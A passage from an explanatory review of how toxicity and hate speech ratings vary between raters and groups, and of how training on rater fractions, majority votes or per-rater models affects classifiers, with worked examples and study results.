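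Smaller gaps between groups explain almost none of the disagreement about a single comment. If 41% of LGBTQ raters and 30% of other raters would call a comment toxic, two LGBTQ raters would disagree 48% of the time, slightly more often than one rater from each group (46%). Similarly, Kumar and colleagues found that adjusting a classifier's threshold for each person improved accuracy far more than adjusting it for each demographic group.

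Members of targeted groups also disagree with each other. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) treats this disagreement as useful information, because a comment that divides the people with the most experience of such abuse may need especially careful review. A single fraction for "the LGBTQ view" would hide that disagreement, as a fraction for the whole pool does.

### What the surveys can't establish

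These studies show associations rather than causes because researchers can't randomly assign people to an identity. LGBTQ raters may also differ from others in age, education, politics and the sites they use. Kumar and colleagues adjusted for many such differences, but only those they measured. The dialect and context experiments are better suited to causal questions because the researchers varied what raters saw.

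Even a reliable difference between rater groups may hold only for the comments and categories studied. *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD* (2026) examined 44,813 ratings from the Measuring Hate Speech corpus to find which kinds of language went with higher hate speech ratings from white raters and from people of color. It cautions against treating the differences as "stable properties of racial groups or individual annotators". It also groups Black, Asian and Latino raters together, although surveys that separate them find differences.

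Most of the identities are self-reported, and online panels may attract unusual members of each group. Sap and colleagues' larger sample was 59% liberal and 29% conservative, and only 3% of Kumar and colleagues' participants were 65 or older. *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* used a panel designed to resemble the American population. But according to *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025), only 65 of the panel's 262 raters were not white, so comparisons between smaller racial groups rely on few people.

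The categories also come mainly from the United States. Sap and colleagues suggest studying caste in India, which an American survey would not normally cover. *Beyond Consensus* lists datasets that record the backgrounds of raters outside the United States, including Indonesian ratings with the rater's religion and presidential vote, Arabic ratings of misogyny, and English hate speech ratings from Australia, Britain, Singapore and South Africa as well as the United States.

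### Reweighting a pool

If a pool has too few people from some group, a researcher can give their answers more weight. Survey organizations do this routinely, and Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, apply the method to training data. The weight of a rater in group s is

weight = (group's share of the target population) ÷ (group's share of the rater pool)

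Suppose 10 of 100 raters come from the group in which 70% say "toxic". Weighting the raters to represent an evenly divided population gives each of the 10 a weight of 0.5 ÷ 0.1 = 5 and each of the other 90 a weight of 0.5 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 0.56. The group's 7 toxic answers then count as 35, and the other raters' 18 count as 10. The total weight is still 100, so the fraction rises from 0.25 to 0.45.

Weighting makes the estimate less precise because it depends heavily on ten people. By a standard approximation, the 100 weighted ratings are as informative as 36 unweighted ones. With four raters per comment, most comments would have no rater from the group, so weighting could not add the group's view of those comments. A classifier trained on many comments can partly make up for this if the group's members rate similar comments in similar ways.

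Eckman and colleagues tested this with simulated raters. They started from 3,000 tweets with real ratings and created two equally common types of people, a tolerant type less likely to call a tweet offensive and a strict type more likely to. Some training sets had six ratings per tweet from the tolerant type and three from the strict type. The PAIR method duplicated the three strict ratings so that each type had six.

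Without the correction, the more the two types differed, the further the classifier's scores were from the population's fractions. The correction made the scores match the fractions about as well as those from a classifier trained on a balanced pool. It had little effect on how well the classifier assigned yes-or-no labels, since many scores can shift without crossing the threshold. It also didn't clearly help with hate speech, the rarer category, except on contested tweets.

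The simulation was an ideal case for the correction because the researchers knew which two types of people mattered and how common each was. With real raters, weighting assumes that the people in the pool answer like the rest of their group. Suppose 70% of the group's crowd workers object to the comment but only 50% of the whole group would. The true fraction in the evenly divided population is then 0.35, but weighting still gives 0.45. Weighting by race also wouldn't correct a political imbalance in the pool, and Sap and colleagues found that politics predicted some ratings better than race did. Researchers can weight by several characteristics at once, but they need population figures for each and enough raters in every combination.

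### Whose judgment should count

Weighting ratings also requires choosing a target population, and that choice can't be made statistically. Researchers have proposed at least three: the people a comment targets, the members of the community where it appears, and the general public.

Goyal and colleagues argue for asking the people targeted. Those people bear most of the harm, and they may recognize coded insults that outsiders miss or friendly uses of words that outsiders find offensive. Suvarna and colleagues go further and use the targeted group's ratings as the correct labels when training and testing classifiers. This suits their study because they asked whether a post would be toxic to the group it concerned, which members can answer partly from experience and outsiders have to guess. If raters are asked whether a comment would make them leave, outsiders know their own reactions as well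 as members know theirs.

Deciding who speaks for a group is difficult. In *ModelCitizens*, Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.30 for posts about LGBTQ people to 0.47 for posts about women, so the raters were far from unanimous. A comment can also target several groups or set two against each other, and Goyal and colleagues say that more research is needed on what to do when specialized pools disagree. They add that people can be biased against their own community. This approach can also distress raters, since it asks them to read abuse directed at themselves. To limit this, the researchers capped the share of comments that Perspective scored as likely to be toxic at 30%.

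Testing classifiers can't establish whether targeted groups give better labels. Goyal and colleagues trained one classifier on each pool's ratings. On HateCheck, a collection of test cases for hate speech, the classifier trained on the LGBTQ pool did best, with an AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.75 for the control pool and 0.71 for the African American pool. On Civil Comments it did worst, with an AUC of 0.87, compared with 0.90 for the control pool and 0.91 for the African American pool. Both tests measure agreement with labels that other people chose, so a classifier could score lower because it accurately reproduced a targeted group's view.

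Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that makes people leave a conversation, which is a reason to have a community's own members rate its comments, since they are the people who might take part. A forum for boxing fans and a support group for bereaved parents can reasonably have different standards. Sap and colleagues urge developers to consider everyone a system affects, and mention juries of users as an alternative to leaving decisions to platforms. However, a pool of current members leaves out anyone whom abuse has already driven away, and those who remain may have become used to it, as Kumar and colleagues suspect of people who often see others targeted.

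Eckman and colleagues argue for matching the population that a system serves, which for a large platform may be close to the general public. This gives every person equal weight and stops a company from choosing a pool whose answers it likes. Researchers can also check the match against official statistics. But small groups have little influence, even on comments about themselves. If the group in the opening example makes up 10% of the public, an accurate survey finds that 25% of people object to the comment. A majority rule then leaves it up, although 70% of the group it may concern most would object.

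Professional moderators and safety specialists could also decide the labels, and their judgments can differ sharply from those of all these groups. In Aroyo and colleagues' data, 30% of the 350 conversations were called unsafe by experts but safe by the majority of raters, and the reverse happened for 4%.

A dataset can store a separate fraction for each group, here 0.7 and 0.2, so that each site can weight the groups to match the population it chooses. To reduce the standard error of both fractions to 0.1, a company would need 21 raters from the first group and 16 from outside it. That is 37 raters for one comment, whereas a comment in Civil Comments usually gets four.

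## Training experiments: fractions against majority votes

Developers have to turn ratings into training targets, whoever supplies them. Wulczyn and colleagues found that classifiers of Wikipedia comments performed better when trained on rater fractions than on majority votes. Later comparisons have had more mixed results, partly because many had fewer raters per comment and they measured success differently.

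### How each label changes the model

With f for the rater fraction (earlier, the same letter stood for the slip rate) and q for the model's score, the cross-entropy loss introduced earlier is

L = −[f log q + (1 − f) log(1 − q)]

A neural network first computes a raw output z, which can be any number, and then converts it to a score between 0 and 1 with q = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−z). Training shifts z in the direction that lowers the loss. The strength of the push depends on the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as z changes. It is the product of two rates:

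- rate at which L changes with q: (q − f) ÷ [q(1 − q)]
- rate at which q changes with z: q(1 − q)

The q(1 − q) terms cancel, so the gradient is q − f. It is zero when q = f, and the loss is lowest there.

Suppose the model already gives a score of 0.7 to the earlier comment that seven of ten raters called toxic. With the soft label, the gradient is 0, so this comment no longer moves the score in either direction. With the hard label, the target is 1 and the gradient is −0.3, so training keeps raising z. The gradient would reach 0 only at a score of exactly 1, which no finite z produces.

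The soft-label loss also equals the average loss over the individual ratings. At a score of 0.7, each of the seven "toxic" ratings has a gradient of −0.3 and each of the three "not toxic" ratings has a gradient of 0.7. These sum to 7 × (−0.3) + 3 × 0.7 = 0. A developer can therefore train on either the fraction or the separate ratings and aim for the same result, if every comment has the same number of raters. In Civil Comments, a few comments have thousands of ratings, so training on separate ratings would give those comments far more weight.

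In practice, a model can't adjust its score for one comment without affecting similar ones. If the majority votes on similar comments differ, even a model trained only on those votes will give the comments intermediate scores. Anand, Mokhberian and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Blame the Data, Blame the Model*, trained classifiers on three datasets of offensive or hateful posts, with one aggregated label per post. The classifiers tended to give that label a lower probability when raters had disagreed, although the training labels didn't record the disagreement. The correlations between agreement and this probability were 0.37, 0.44 and 0.45.

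Hard labels therefore preserve some traces of disagreement. But a comment that four of ten raters call an attack gets the same target, 0, as a question about train times, so the model learns to treat the hostile words in the first comment as harmless.

### Other ways of training on disagreement

Some studies use KL divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another:

KL = f log(f ÷ q) + (1 − f) log[(1 − f) ÷ (1 − q)]

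KL divergence is the cross-entropy minus the loss that remains when q = f. That remainder doesn't depend on the model, so the two losses have the same gradient and train the model in the same way.

Inverse KL divergence swaps f and q in the formula, which penalizes overconfidence less. If f is 0.7 and q is 0.99, ordinary KL is 0.78 and inverse KL is 0.31. If raters split 60/30/10 over three labels, inverse KL is 0 when the model matches the split and 0.51 when it puts everything on the most popular label. Inverse KL favors a single label only when the model is unable to match the raters. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (Singh, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) incorrectly states that, for the 60/30/10 split, inverse KL is lowest when the model puts everything on the most popular label.

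Squared error, (q − f)², is also lowest at q = f, but its gradient with respect to the raw output is 2(q − f)q(1 − q), which is tiny when q is close to 0 or 1. A model trained with squared error therefore corrects overconfident predictions slowly. When f is 0.7 and q is 0.99, for example, the gradient is 0.006, compared with 0.29 for cross-entropy.

A developer can also keep the hard label and add the soft label as an extra task. In *Beyond Black & White*, Fornaciari, Plank and colleagues (2021) gave a network two outputs, one for the hard label and one for the raters' distribution, and minimized the sum of the two losses. They tested it on tagging parts of speech and on deciding whether a stem belongs to a word. With majority votes as the hard label and inverse KL as the loss for the extra task, accuracy rose from 75.2% to 76.0% for tagging and from 71.3% to 77.5% for stems, but the F1 score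 for stems, which combines precision and recall, fell from 58.9 to 57.9. Both tasks have more definite right answers than toxicity does, so the gains are only weak evidence that the method would help classify abusive comments.

Another variant draws one rater's answer at random on each pass through the data. The comment with seven "toxic" ratings would have a target of 1 in about 70% of passes and 0 in the rest. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) prove in *Same Target, Different Basins* that the expected loss and gradient are the same as with the soft label. Individual updates vary more, and the extra variation is greatest where raters disagree most.

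Label smoothing looks similar to soft labels but contains no information about disagreement. It might replace every 1 with 0.95 and every 0 with 0.05, so a comment that all ten raters called toxic and one that only six called toxic would both get 0.95. Fornaciari and colleagues point out that soft labels reduce the model's confidence only on the unclear cases.

### Measuring how close a model is to its raters

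Suppose 60% of a comment's raters call it toxic. The table compares three possible scores, using 0.5 as the threshold.

| Score | Matches the majority vote? | Cross-entropy | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | Yes | 1.85 | 0.152 |
| 0.60 | Yes | 0.67 | 0 |
| 0.49 | No | 0.70 | 0.012 |

If a small majority of raters call a comment toxic, scores of 0.99 and 0.60 both count as correct when measuring accuracy, and 0.49 counts as wrong, even though 0.49 is much closer than 0.99 to the fraction of raters who called it toxic. Accuracy can therefore fail to reflect both improvements and declines in how closely scores match the raters' answers. For example, if a model's score for a comment that every rater finds harmless rises from 0.02 to 0.30, the classification still counts as correct.

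Researchers use several measures that compare scores with fractions:

- *Cross-entropy* and *KL divergence*, averaged over the test comments, penalize confident mistakes heavily.
- The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between score and fraction. It penalizes extreme mistakes less heavily.
- *Manhattan distance* is 2|q − f| when there are two possible labels.
- *Spearman correlation* considers only rankings, so it ignores whether the scores themselves are too high or too low.
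- *Entropy correlation* tests whether the model is most uncertain about the comments that divide raters most.

When there are few raters, the expected Manhattan distance can be lower for a wrong score than for the correct one. Suppose 20% of all potential raters would call a comment sexist and three people rate it. About half the time, none of the three will call it sexist, so a score of 0 has a slightly lower expected distance (0.40) than the correct score of 0.2 (0.41). Expected cross-entropy and the expected Brier score are both lowest at 0.2.

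The choice of measure can change which system scores best. *What Majority Labels Hide* (Bazaid and Zubiaga, 2026) reports that in EXIST 2023, a competition on detecting sexist tweets, the team that ranked first against majority labels ranked only 14th to 16th against the raters' distributions. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) found that most papers proposing new ways to learn from disagreement still tested them against hard labels. More recent competitions have made the distribution itself a target, as *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) did in one of its two tasks.

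### Wikipedia comments with ten raters

Wulczyn and colleagues compared fractions with majority votes as training targets in four pairs of models. The models were logistic regressions and small neural networks, and each took either whole words or short runs of characters as input. The researchers trained every model on three fifths of the comments, trying 15 random combinations of settings for each and keeping the best.

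| Model and input | AUC, votes | AUC, fractions | Spearman, votes | Spearman, fractions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, words | 94.62 | 95.55 | 53.16 | 65.20 |
| Logistic regression, characters | 96.18 | 96.24 | 59.20 | 66.68 |
| Neural network, words | 95.25 | 96.15 | 56.11 | 66.33 |
| Neural network, characters | 95.90 | 96.59 | 58.77 | 68.17 |

Models trained on fractions did better in every pair and on both measures. The gain of 0.06 in AUC for logistic regression on characters is too small to mean much, particularly as the researchers give no margins of error. They also report scores on the same comments they used to choose the settings, which probably raises all eight models' scores a little.

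Training on fractions instead of majority votes raises the Spearman correlation by 7 to 12 points. Wulczyn and colleagues expected a large gain because this measure uses the fractions, which are missing from the training data of models trained on votes. The size of the gain is also plausible because many comments are nearly harmless. If 2% of people would call one comment an attack and 10% would call another one an attack, a majority of ten raters will almost never call either an attack. The two comments therefore almost always get the same majority label, and a model can learn to rank the second higher only from the fractions, which average 0.02 and 0.10.

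The gain in AUC is more surprising because AUC here measures how well a model predicts majority votes, which the other models were trained on. Fractions likely help because they are more informative about borderline comments. When one rater in ten changes their answer, the fraction moves by 0.1, but the majority vote may switch from 0 to 1.

The neural network trained on majority votes has a Spearman correlation of 58.77, which is between the earlier figures for one human rater (53.6) and a group of three (64.8). Training the same network on fractions raises the correlation to 68.17, about the same as for a group of five (68.3). These comparisons are rough because the human figures come from a different sample of comments.

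### Hate speech posts with three raters

In HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 social media posts, three crowd workers labeled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, trained three versions of the language model BERT on this data. One learned from majority votes and another from fractions, using KL divergence. The third had a separate output for each of 106 raters and averaged the predictions from these outputs. The researchers tested all three versions against the majority votes on 1,892 posts.

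| Measure | Votes | Fractions | Individual raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all posts | 69.1% | 69.1% | 68.8% |
| Accuracy, unanimous posts | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Accuracy, contested posts | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Accuracy, hate speech/offensive splits | 59.5% | 60.5% | 55.3% |
| Average confidence when wrong on those splits | 0.710 | 0.648 | 0.495 |

Training on fractions instead of majority votes made no significant difference to accuracy on any group of contested posts. Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that changing the training target can't repair the damage done by majority voting. They recommend that dataset builders change the rating task instead, for example by replacing the categories with a graduated scale of harm.

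The accuracy figures can't support that conclusion, because even a perfect model can't always predict a split vote. Suppose 60% of the pool of raters would label a post hate speech and 40% would label it offensive. When three raters split 2–1 on such posts, the majority chooses "hate speech" 60% of the time, so a model that always predicted the more popular label would be right only 60% of the time. The models' 60% accuracy on these splits may be close to the best possible, or well below it if the pool usually leans strongly one way, and three ratings per post are too few to tell which.

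The lower confidence of the model trained on fractions is more encouraging, since a score of 0.71 is too high for an answer that many people would reject. But Muhumuza and colleagues report confidence only on the posts that a model got wrong, and a model that had become less confident about every post would show the same improvement. They don't report how far the models' predictions were from the raters' distributions, which could have settled whether the improvement was real.

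Their evidence about the raters is stronger. Of the 950 contested test posts, 405 were split between hate speech and offensive, with nobody choosing "normal". The raters had highlighted the words that justified their labels. On these posts, the highlighted words overlapped about as much between two raters who chose different labels (0.59 on average, where 1 means identical) as between two who agreed (0.57). Many raters seem to have noticed the same insult and disagreed about how bad it was.

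### Sexism in Arabic comments

Bazaid and Zubiaga directly measured how far classifiers' predictions were from the raters' labels, and separated contested comments from unanimous ones. They collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. Three native speakers of each dialect labeled every comment in that dialect as sexist or not, and they disagreed on 34% of the comments. On a set of 96 repeated comments, raters gave the same answer as before 93.4% of the time on average. That implies that about 3% of ratings were slips, too few to explain most of the disagreements.

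The researchers trained two Arabic language models, MARBERT and AraBERT, on majority votes, on fractions and on each rater's own labels. They did this for each dialect separately and for all three together, which gives eight combinations of model and test set. The table shows the average of the two models' results on the combined test set of 1,347 comments. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the sexist and non-sexist labels, measured against majority votes.

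| Training target | Macro-F1 | Manhattan distance from raters |
|---|---|---|
| Majority votes | 0.765 | 0.496 |
| Fractions | 0.774 | 0.462 |
| Individual raters' labels | 0.774 | 0.447 |

Neither alternative to majority votes clearly changed Macro-F1 in any of the eight combinations. The 95% confidence interval for the difference included zero in all 16 comparisons. The distance from the raters usually fell, but the change was statistically clear in only five comparisons, of which four were decreases and one was an increase.

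The overall averages combine opposite changes on contested and unanimous comments. Training on fractions instead of majority votes brought the models closer to the raters on contested comments in seven of the eight combinations, but moved them further away on unanimous comments in six. All of these changes were statistically clear. Bazaid and Zubiaga explain that training on fractions pulls scores towards the middle, which improves the match with raters when they split but worsens it when they agree.

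Part of the loss on unanimous comments would occur even with a perfect model. If 20% of a large pool of raters would call a comment sexist, three raters will all call it non-sexist 51% of the time. When they do, a model that correctly predicts 0.2 is further from the observed fraction of 0 than an overconfident model that predicts 0.02. Testing the same models against 20 or more raters per comment would show how much of the loss comes from model error rather than from having so few raters.

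Small groups of raters also make it hard to test whether a model can find contested comments. Three raters will all agree by chance on a quarter of the comments that divide the whole pool of raters evenly. Bazaid and Zubiaga ranked comments by how close their scores were to 0.5 and calculated the chance that a contested comment ranked above a unanimous one. This chance was 0.58 to 0.65 for models trained on majority votes and 0.60 to 0.66 for those trained on fractions. Fractions did better in seven of the eight combinations, though by at most 0.04, and a model that only counts words scored about 0.59. These scores are too low for picking out comments for human review, but with three raters even a perfect model would score well below 1.

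The training procedure also slightly favored fractions on the distance measure, which may explain some of the difference in distance. The researchers saved the version of each vote-trained model with the best Macro-F1 during training, but the version of each fraction-trained model with the lowest distance.

Bazaid and Zubiaga also made the same comparison with prompts, asking GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, either whether a comment was sexist or how many of three Arabic-speaking raters would say so. On the combined test set, asking for a count lowered the distance from 0.467 to 0.398 and raised Macro-F1 from 0.799 to 0.809. Asking for a count usually made four smaller Arabic models worse. One of them, Fanar, gave numbers above the maximum of 3 in 958 of its 1,347 answers.

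Majority-vote scores also did not show what kinds of mistakes the models made. GPT-5.6 Terra and the vote-trained AraBERT had similar Macro-F1 scores (0.799 and 0.771), but GPT tended to flag too many comments and AraBERT missed subtler sexism. Among 89 comments that GPT wrongly flagged and both trained models got right, 35 gave religious or modesty advice. All three raters had called 23 of those 35 non-sexist. The trained models missed statements such as one that a wife's duty is obedience and raising children.

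### Images and sentences with many raters

Datasets with dozens of ratings per item give a much better estimate of what the whole pool of raters thinks. Few of them cover toxicity, so the best-controlled comparisons come from other tasks.

Gheibi and Ghazizadeh used CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs that people sorted into ten categories, such as cats and trucks. Each photograph has about 50 ratings. They trained the same image classifier on different targets, ten times each, and compared its predictions with the full distribution of ratings for each photograph.

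| Training target | Cross-entropy | Accuracy | Entropy correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority votes | 0.728 | 85.7% | 0.29 |
| Label smoothing | 0.626 | 85.9% | 0.21 |
| Fractions | 0.510 | 86.9% | 0.39 |
| One random rating per pass | 0.505 | 87.0% | 0.39 |

Training on fractions instead of majority votes lowers cross-entropy by 30%, while accuracy changes by little more than the usual variation between runs. Label smoothing achieves some of the reduction in cross-entropy by making the model less confident overall. But it gives a lower entropy correlation than training on votes, so the model's uncertainty corresponds less closely to which photographs raters disagreed on.

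To simulate smaller datasets, the researchers drew between 5 and 50 ratings per photograph from the full distribution. With five ratings, the cross-entropy was 0.586 when training on fractions and 0.560 when training on a rating drawn at random in each pass. Both drawing ratings at random and going through them in a fixed order did better than fractions at every size they tried. However, they ran each version only five times, and no single difference remained significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. Since the expected loss is the same, any advantage must come from how training proceeds. Perhaps a model can memorize a constant but inaccurate fraction more easily than a target that keeps changing.

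Even training on fractions from five ratings gave a lower cross-entropy (0.586) than training on majority votes from the full set of ratings (0.728). The two results come from different numbers of runs, but the gap is large. At least for photographs, a model seems to learn more about the raters' distribution from a rough fraction than from a very reliable majority vote.

Singh and colleagues compared training on majority votes with training on fractions in three tasks: deciding whether one sentence follows from another, rating the politeness of text, and sorting photographs from CIFAR-10H, with ambiguous ones overrepresented. They used existing models to turn the text and images into numbers and trained only a small network on top, which minimized other differences between the versions. Each result is an average of ten runs.

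| Task | Ratings per item | Accuracy, votes | Accuracy, fractions | KL, votes | KL, fractions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs | 100 | 51.8% | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.319 |
| Politeness | 6.7 | 52.0% | 52.0% | 0.430 | 0.361 |
| Photographs | 50 | 78.5% | 78.1% | 0.596 | 0.406 |

Training on fractions reduced KL divergence significantly on all three tasks but improved accuracy only for the sentence pairs. KL fell by 32% for photographs, 13% for sentence pairs and 16% for politeness, an average of 20%. The paper gives the average as 32%, which is its result for photographs alone. The politeness result is the most relevant to toxicity because the task concerns a social judgment and uses a realistic number of raters. On that task, predictions came moderately closer to the raters' distributions, but accuracy stayed the same.

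New ratings can improve a dataset by correcting wrong labels and by recording disagreement. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) separated these effects by training image classifiers on the original labels, on new majority votes and on new fractions. For a set of ambiguous images, using the fractions instead of the new majority votes raised accuracy by 4.0 to 7.1 percentage points. This gain can't come from corrected labels, because the votes and fractions came from the same ratings.

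Results for text are less consistent. In *Don't Waste a Single Annotation*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2023) asked annotators for their confidence and second-choice label in addition to a label. They found that soft labels built from this information improved performance and calibration on a hard-label test set. In *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* (2026), soft labels brought predictions closer to the annotators' distribution but did not raise F1.

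### Leaving out contested comments

Some developers remove the comments that divide raters most. Pachinger, Goldzycher and colleagues (2025), in *A Disaggregated Dataset on English Offensiveness Containing Spans*, had data science students re-rate 1,983 of the Wikipedia comments from Jigsaw's first Kaggle contest, usually with five students per comment. A comment with three toxic votes out of five counted as toxic, and one with at most one toxic vote counted as non-toxic. The researchers discarded comments with two toxic votes so that the dataset would not label a comment harmless when a sizable minority objected to it.

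The best classifier trained on the remaining comments, a version of the language model RoBERTa, had a good F1 score of 0.90 for toxic comments. But the test comments had gone through the same filter, so the score doesn't show how the classifier would handle a comment that two of five people find toxic, which a working moderation system can't discard. The filter also raised Krippendorff's alpha from 0.57 to 0.64, although no rater changed an answer.

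Pachinger and colleagues did not compare their rule with training on fractions. Training on fractions would have kept the discarded comments, with a target of 0.4. Fornaciari and colleagues cite earlier work in which training only on high-agreement items made performance worse. The low-agreement tweets in *Agreeing to Disagree* were also useful for training. Dropping contested comments therefore seems hard to justify unless most of the disagreement comes from careless raters.

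### When majority votes do as well

Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison in *Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation*, testing 14 training methods on six datasets with language models of different sizes. Training on fractions and training on every rating separately, two of the simplest methods, did best overall. Each clearly beat training on majority votes in 68 of 78 combinations of dataset, model and measure. More elaborate methods, including several that trained directly on the evaluation measures, usually did no better.

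Eight of the ten combinations in which fractions did not clearly win come from the three toxicity-related datasets, which cover hate speech, offensive tweets and misogyny. On these datasets, fractions clearly beat majority votes in 18 of the 20 combinations that measured closeness to the raters' distribution, but in only 4 of the 10 that used accuracy or Macro-F1 to measure agreement with the majority vote.

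One reason is that a model trained on majority votes is trained to predict the same label it is tested on. Suppose a model can't distinguish between ten comments. Six have a fraction of 0.7, so their majority vote is "toxic", and four have a fraction of 0. A model trained on votes gives all ten a score of 0.6. With a threshold of 0.5, it labels them all toxic, which is correct for six. A model trained on fractions gives them 0.42 and labels them all non-toxic, which is correct for only four. The score of 0.42 is an accurate estimate of the average fraction, but 0.5 is the wrong threshold for predicting the vote from it. AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, which may help explain why training on fractions gave a higher AUC than training on votes in the Wikipedia study, while other studies found no gain in accuracy or Macro-F1.

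Fractions also can't help where raters are unanimous, because the hard and soft labels are then identical. They can help only a little in a dataset where nearly all raters agree on nearly every comment. All three raters agreed on 66% of the Arabic comments and 51% of the HateXplain training posts, so the training targets differed only for the rest. With ten raters, most of the Wikipedia comments had at least one dissenter.

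Having few raters makes fractions less accurate too. If the pool is evenly divided over a comment, the fraction from three raters has a standard error of 0.29 as an estimate of p, the share of the pool that would call the comment toxic. Their majority vote is nearly as informative. Near an even split, the chance of a "toxic" majority rises 1.5 times as fast as p, so an estimate of p from the majority vote has a standard error of 0.5 ÷ 1.5, or 0.33. With a single rater, the vote and the fraction are identical.

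Fractions have a larger advantage for comments that only a small minority would call toxic, because majority votes rarely reflect such minorities. A site that removes only what most people object to gains little from knowing whether 2% or 10% of raters object to a comment, but a researcher ranking millions of comments by hostility may need to know. Model developers may also care about fairness as well as accuracy. Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay between Human Label Variation and Model Fairness*, found that training on disagreement made models fairer in some configurations, even without any method designed to reduce bias.

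## Models that predict individual raters

A fraction records how many raters objected to a comment but not which ones. Suppose the same four people rate two comments. Raters 1 and 2 object to the first, which contains a swear word, and raters 3 and 4 object to the second, which sneers at immigrants, so both comments get a fraction of 0.5. If a third comment contains both the swear word and the sneer, and each rater is consistent, all four will object to it. But if raters 1 and 2 had objected to both of the first two comments, probably only they would object to the third. The first two fractions are 0.5 in either case, so they aren't enough to predict whether the third will be 1 or 0.5.

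Majority votes can also make consistent raters look inconsistent. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) gives the example of a phrase that appears in two posts rated by different people. Most raters of one post may find the phrase offensive while most raters of the other do not, even if each person would judge both posts the same way. A classifier trained on the majority votes then gets two contradictory examples. Davani and colleagues instead trained on each rater's answers and then combined the predictions.

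### One output per rater

In their main design, the language model BERT converts a post into 768 numbers. A separate output layer for each rater uses those numbers to estimate the probability that the rater would call the post hateful. The loss for one post is the sum of the cross-entropies for the people who rated it.

A post with three ratings therefore updates BERT and three of the output layers, and leaves the other output layers unchanged. If all the outputs had to be equal, the sum of the raters' losses would be the soft-label loss multiplied by the number of people who rated the post. The separate layers only let the model predict different answers for different raters.

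For a new post, the model predicts how each rater in the dataset would label it. The share of "hateful" labels is the predicted fraction of raters who would call the post hateful, and the more common label is the predicted majority vote.

Davani and colleagues tested this on the Gab Hate Corpus, a set of 27,665 posts from the social network Gab. Eighteen people rated an average of about 4,800 posts each, or about three ratings per post. They also tried using a complete copy of BERT for each rater, and using a single output layer that produces all 18 raters' answers.

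| Model | Precision | Recall | F1, majority votes | F1, individual answers | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on majority votes | 49.5 | 68.8 | 57.3 | – | 20.5 |
| One BERT per rater | 64.0 | 46.1 | 53.5 | 60.9 | 158.4 |
| Single output layer | 66.0 | 50.2 | 56.9 | 60.7 | 22.8 |
| Separate output layers | 59.0 | 60.0 | 59.5 | 63.2 | 22.3 |

Separate layers raised F1 by 2.2 points over training on majority votes, with almost no extra computation. The single output layer did slightly worse than training on majority votes, which is odd because a single layer with 18 outputs has its own weights for each output and is therefore mathematically almost the same as 18 separate layers. The gap of about 2.5 points between the two designs presumably comes from details of the training, and it is larger than the gain over majority votes. The comparison also lacks a model trained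 on the fraction of raters, so some of the gain may come from keeping the disagreement rather than from identifying who disagreed.

In the other six tasks, models predicted whether Reddit comments expressed anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness or surprise. Separate outputs for each rater had a higher F1 than training on majority votes for two emotions and a lower F1 for four, although the ranges across repeated runs overlapped. Some of the 82 raters had labeled fewer than 100 comments, and some had no positive examples of an emotion in the training data. When the researchers kept only the 53 raters with more than 1,000 labels, separate outputs did better on four emotions and worse on two. The paper's summary, "same or better performance" on all seven tasks, is more favorable than these results support. Per-rater training also lowered accuracy on contested posts in the HateXplain study by Muhumuza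 and colleagues. In the Arabic sexism study, it left Macro-F1 about the same but usually brought predictions closer to the raters.

The outputs can also indicate how much people will disagree. Davani and colleagues measured their spread as

spread = (number of "hateful" outputs × number of other outputs) ÷ (number of outputs)²

The variance of the outputs is 0 when they all agree and 0.25 when they split evenly. On the Gab posts, it tracked the raters' actual disagreement better than two standard measures of a classifier's uncertainty. Predictions for individual posts could still be far off. A quarter of raters found "Are the democrats guilty of treason?" hateful, but 39% of the outputs classified it as hateful. All the raters found "It's OK to be a Nazi!!" hateful, but only 44% of the outputs classified it that way.

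Finding contested posts doesn't seem to require knowing which rater gave which label. The researchers also trained a single-output model to predict the amount of disagreement directly. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.47 with the actual disagreement, about the same as those of the per-rater models.

The spread averaged 0.049 when the predicted majority was right and 0.170 when it was wrong. Davani and colleagues suggest sending posts with a high spread to a moderator, or treating an uncertain "not hateful" as "hateful". The second option could flag many harmless posts because they are so common. The averages imply that correctly cleared posts outnumber missed hateful ones by about 15 to 1. If half the missed posts and one in twenty of the correctly cleared posts had a high spread, 60% of the newly flagged posts would be harmless.

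### Jury learning

A separate output layer for each rater needs many ratings from that person, but most raters in Kumar and colleagues' toxicity survey rated only about 20 comments. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Lam and colleagues, 2022) used this dataset and adapted a method from recommender systems, which predict how someone will rate a film partly from the ratings of similar people.

Their model represents the comment, the individual rater and the rater's groups (such as gender, race and political affiliation) as separate lists of numbers. A neural network combines the lists to predict the rating that this person would give the comment on the survey's five-step scale, numbered from 0 to 4. Whoever runs the classifier then chooses whose predicted ratings count:

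1. The user describes the people who should fill 12 jury seats, for example six women and six men, or four Black women and eight people of any background.
2. The system randomly draws matching raters from the dataset.
3. It predicts each person's rating of the comment and averages the 12 predictions.
4. It repeats the draw to make 100 juries and takes the median of their averages.

If three juries had averages of 0.8, 1.1 and 1.9, the median would be 1.1. Gordon and colleagues count a result of 1 ("slightly toxic") or more as toxic. The median limits the influence of a few unusual juries, and the share of juries on each side of 1 shows how much the decision depends on which jurors are drawn.

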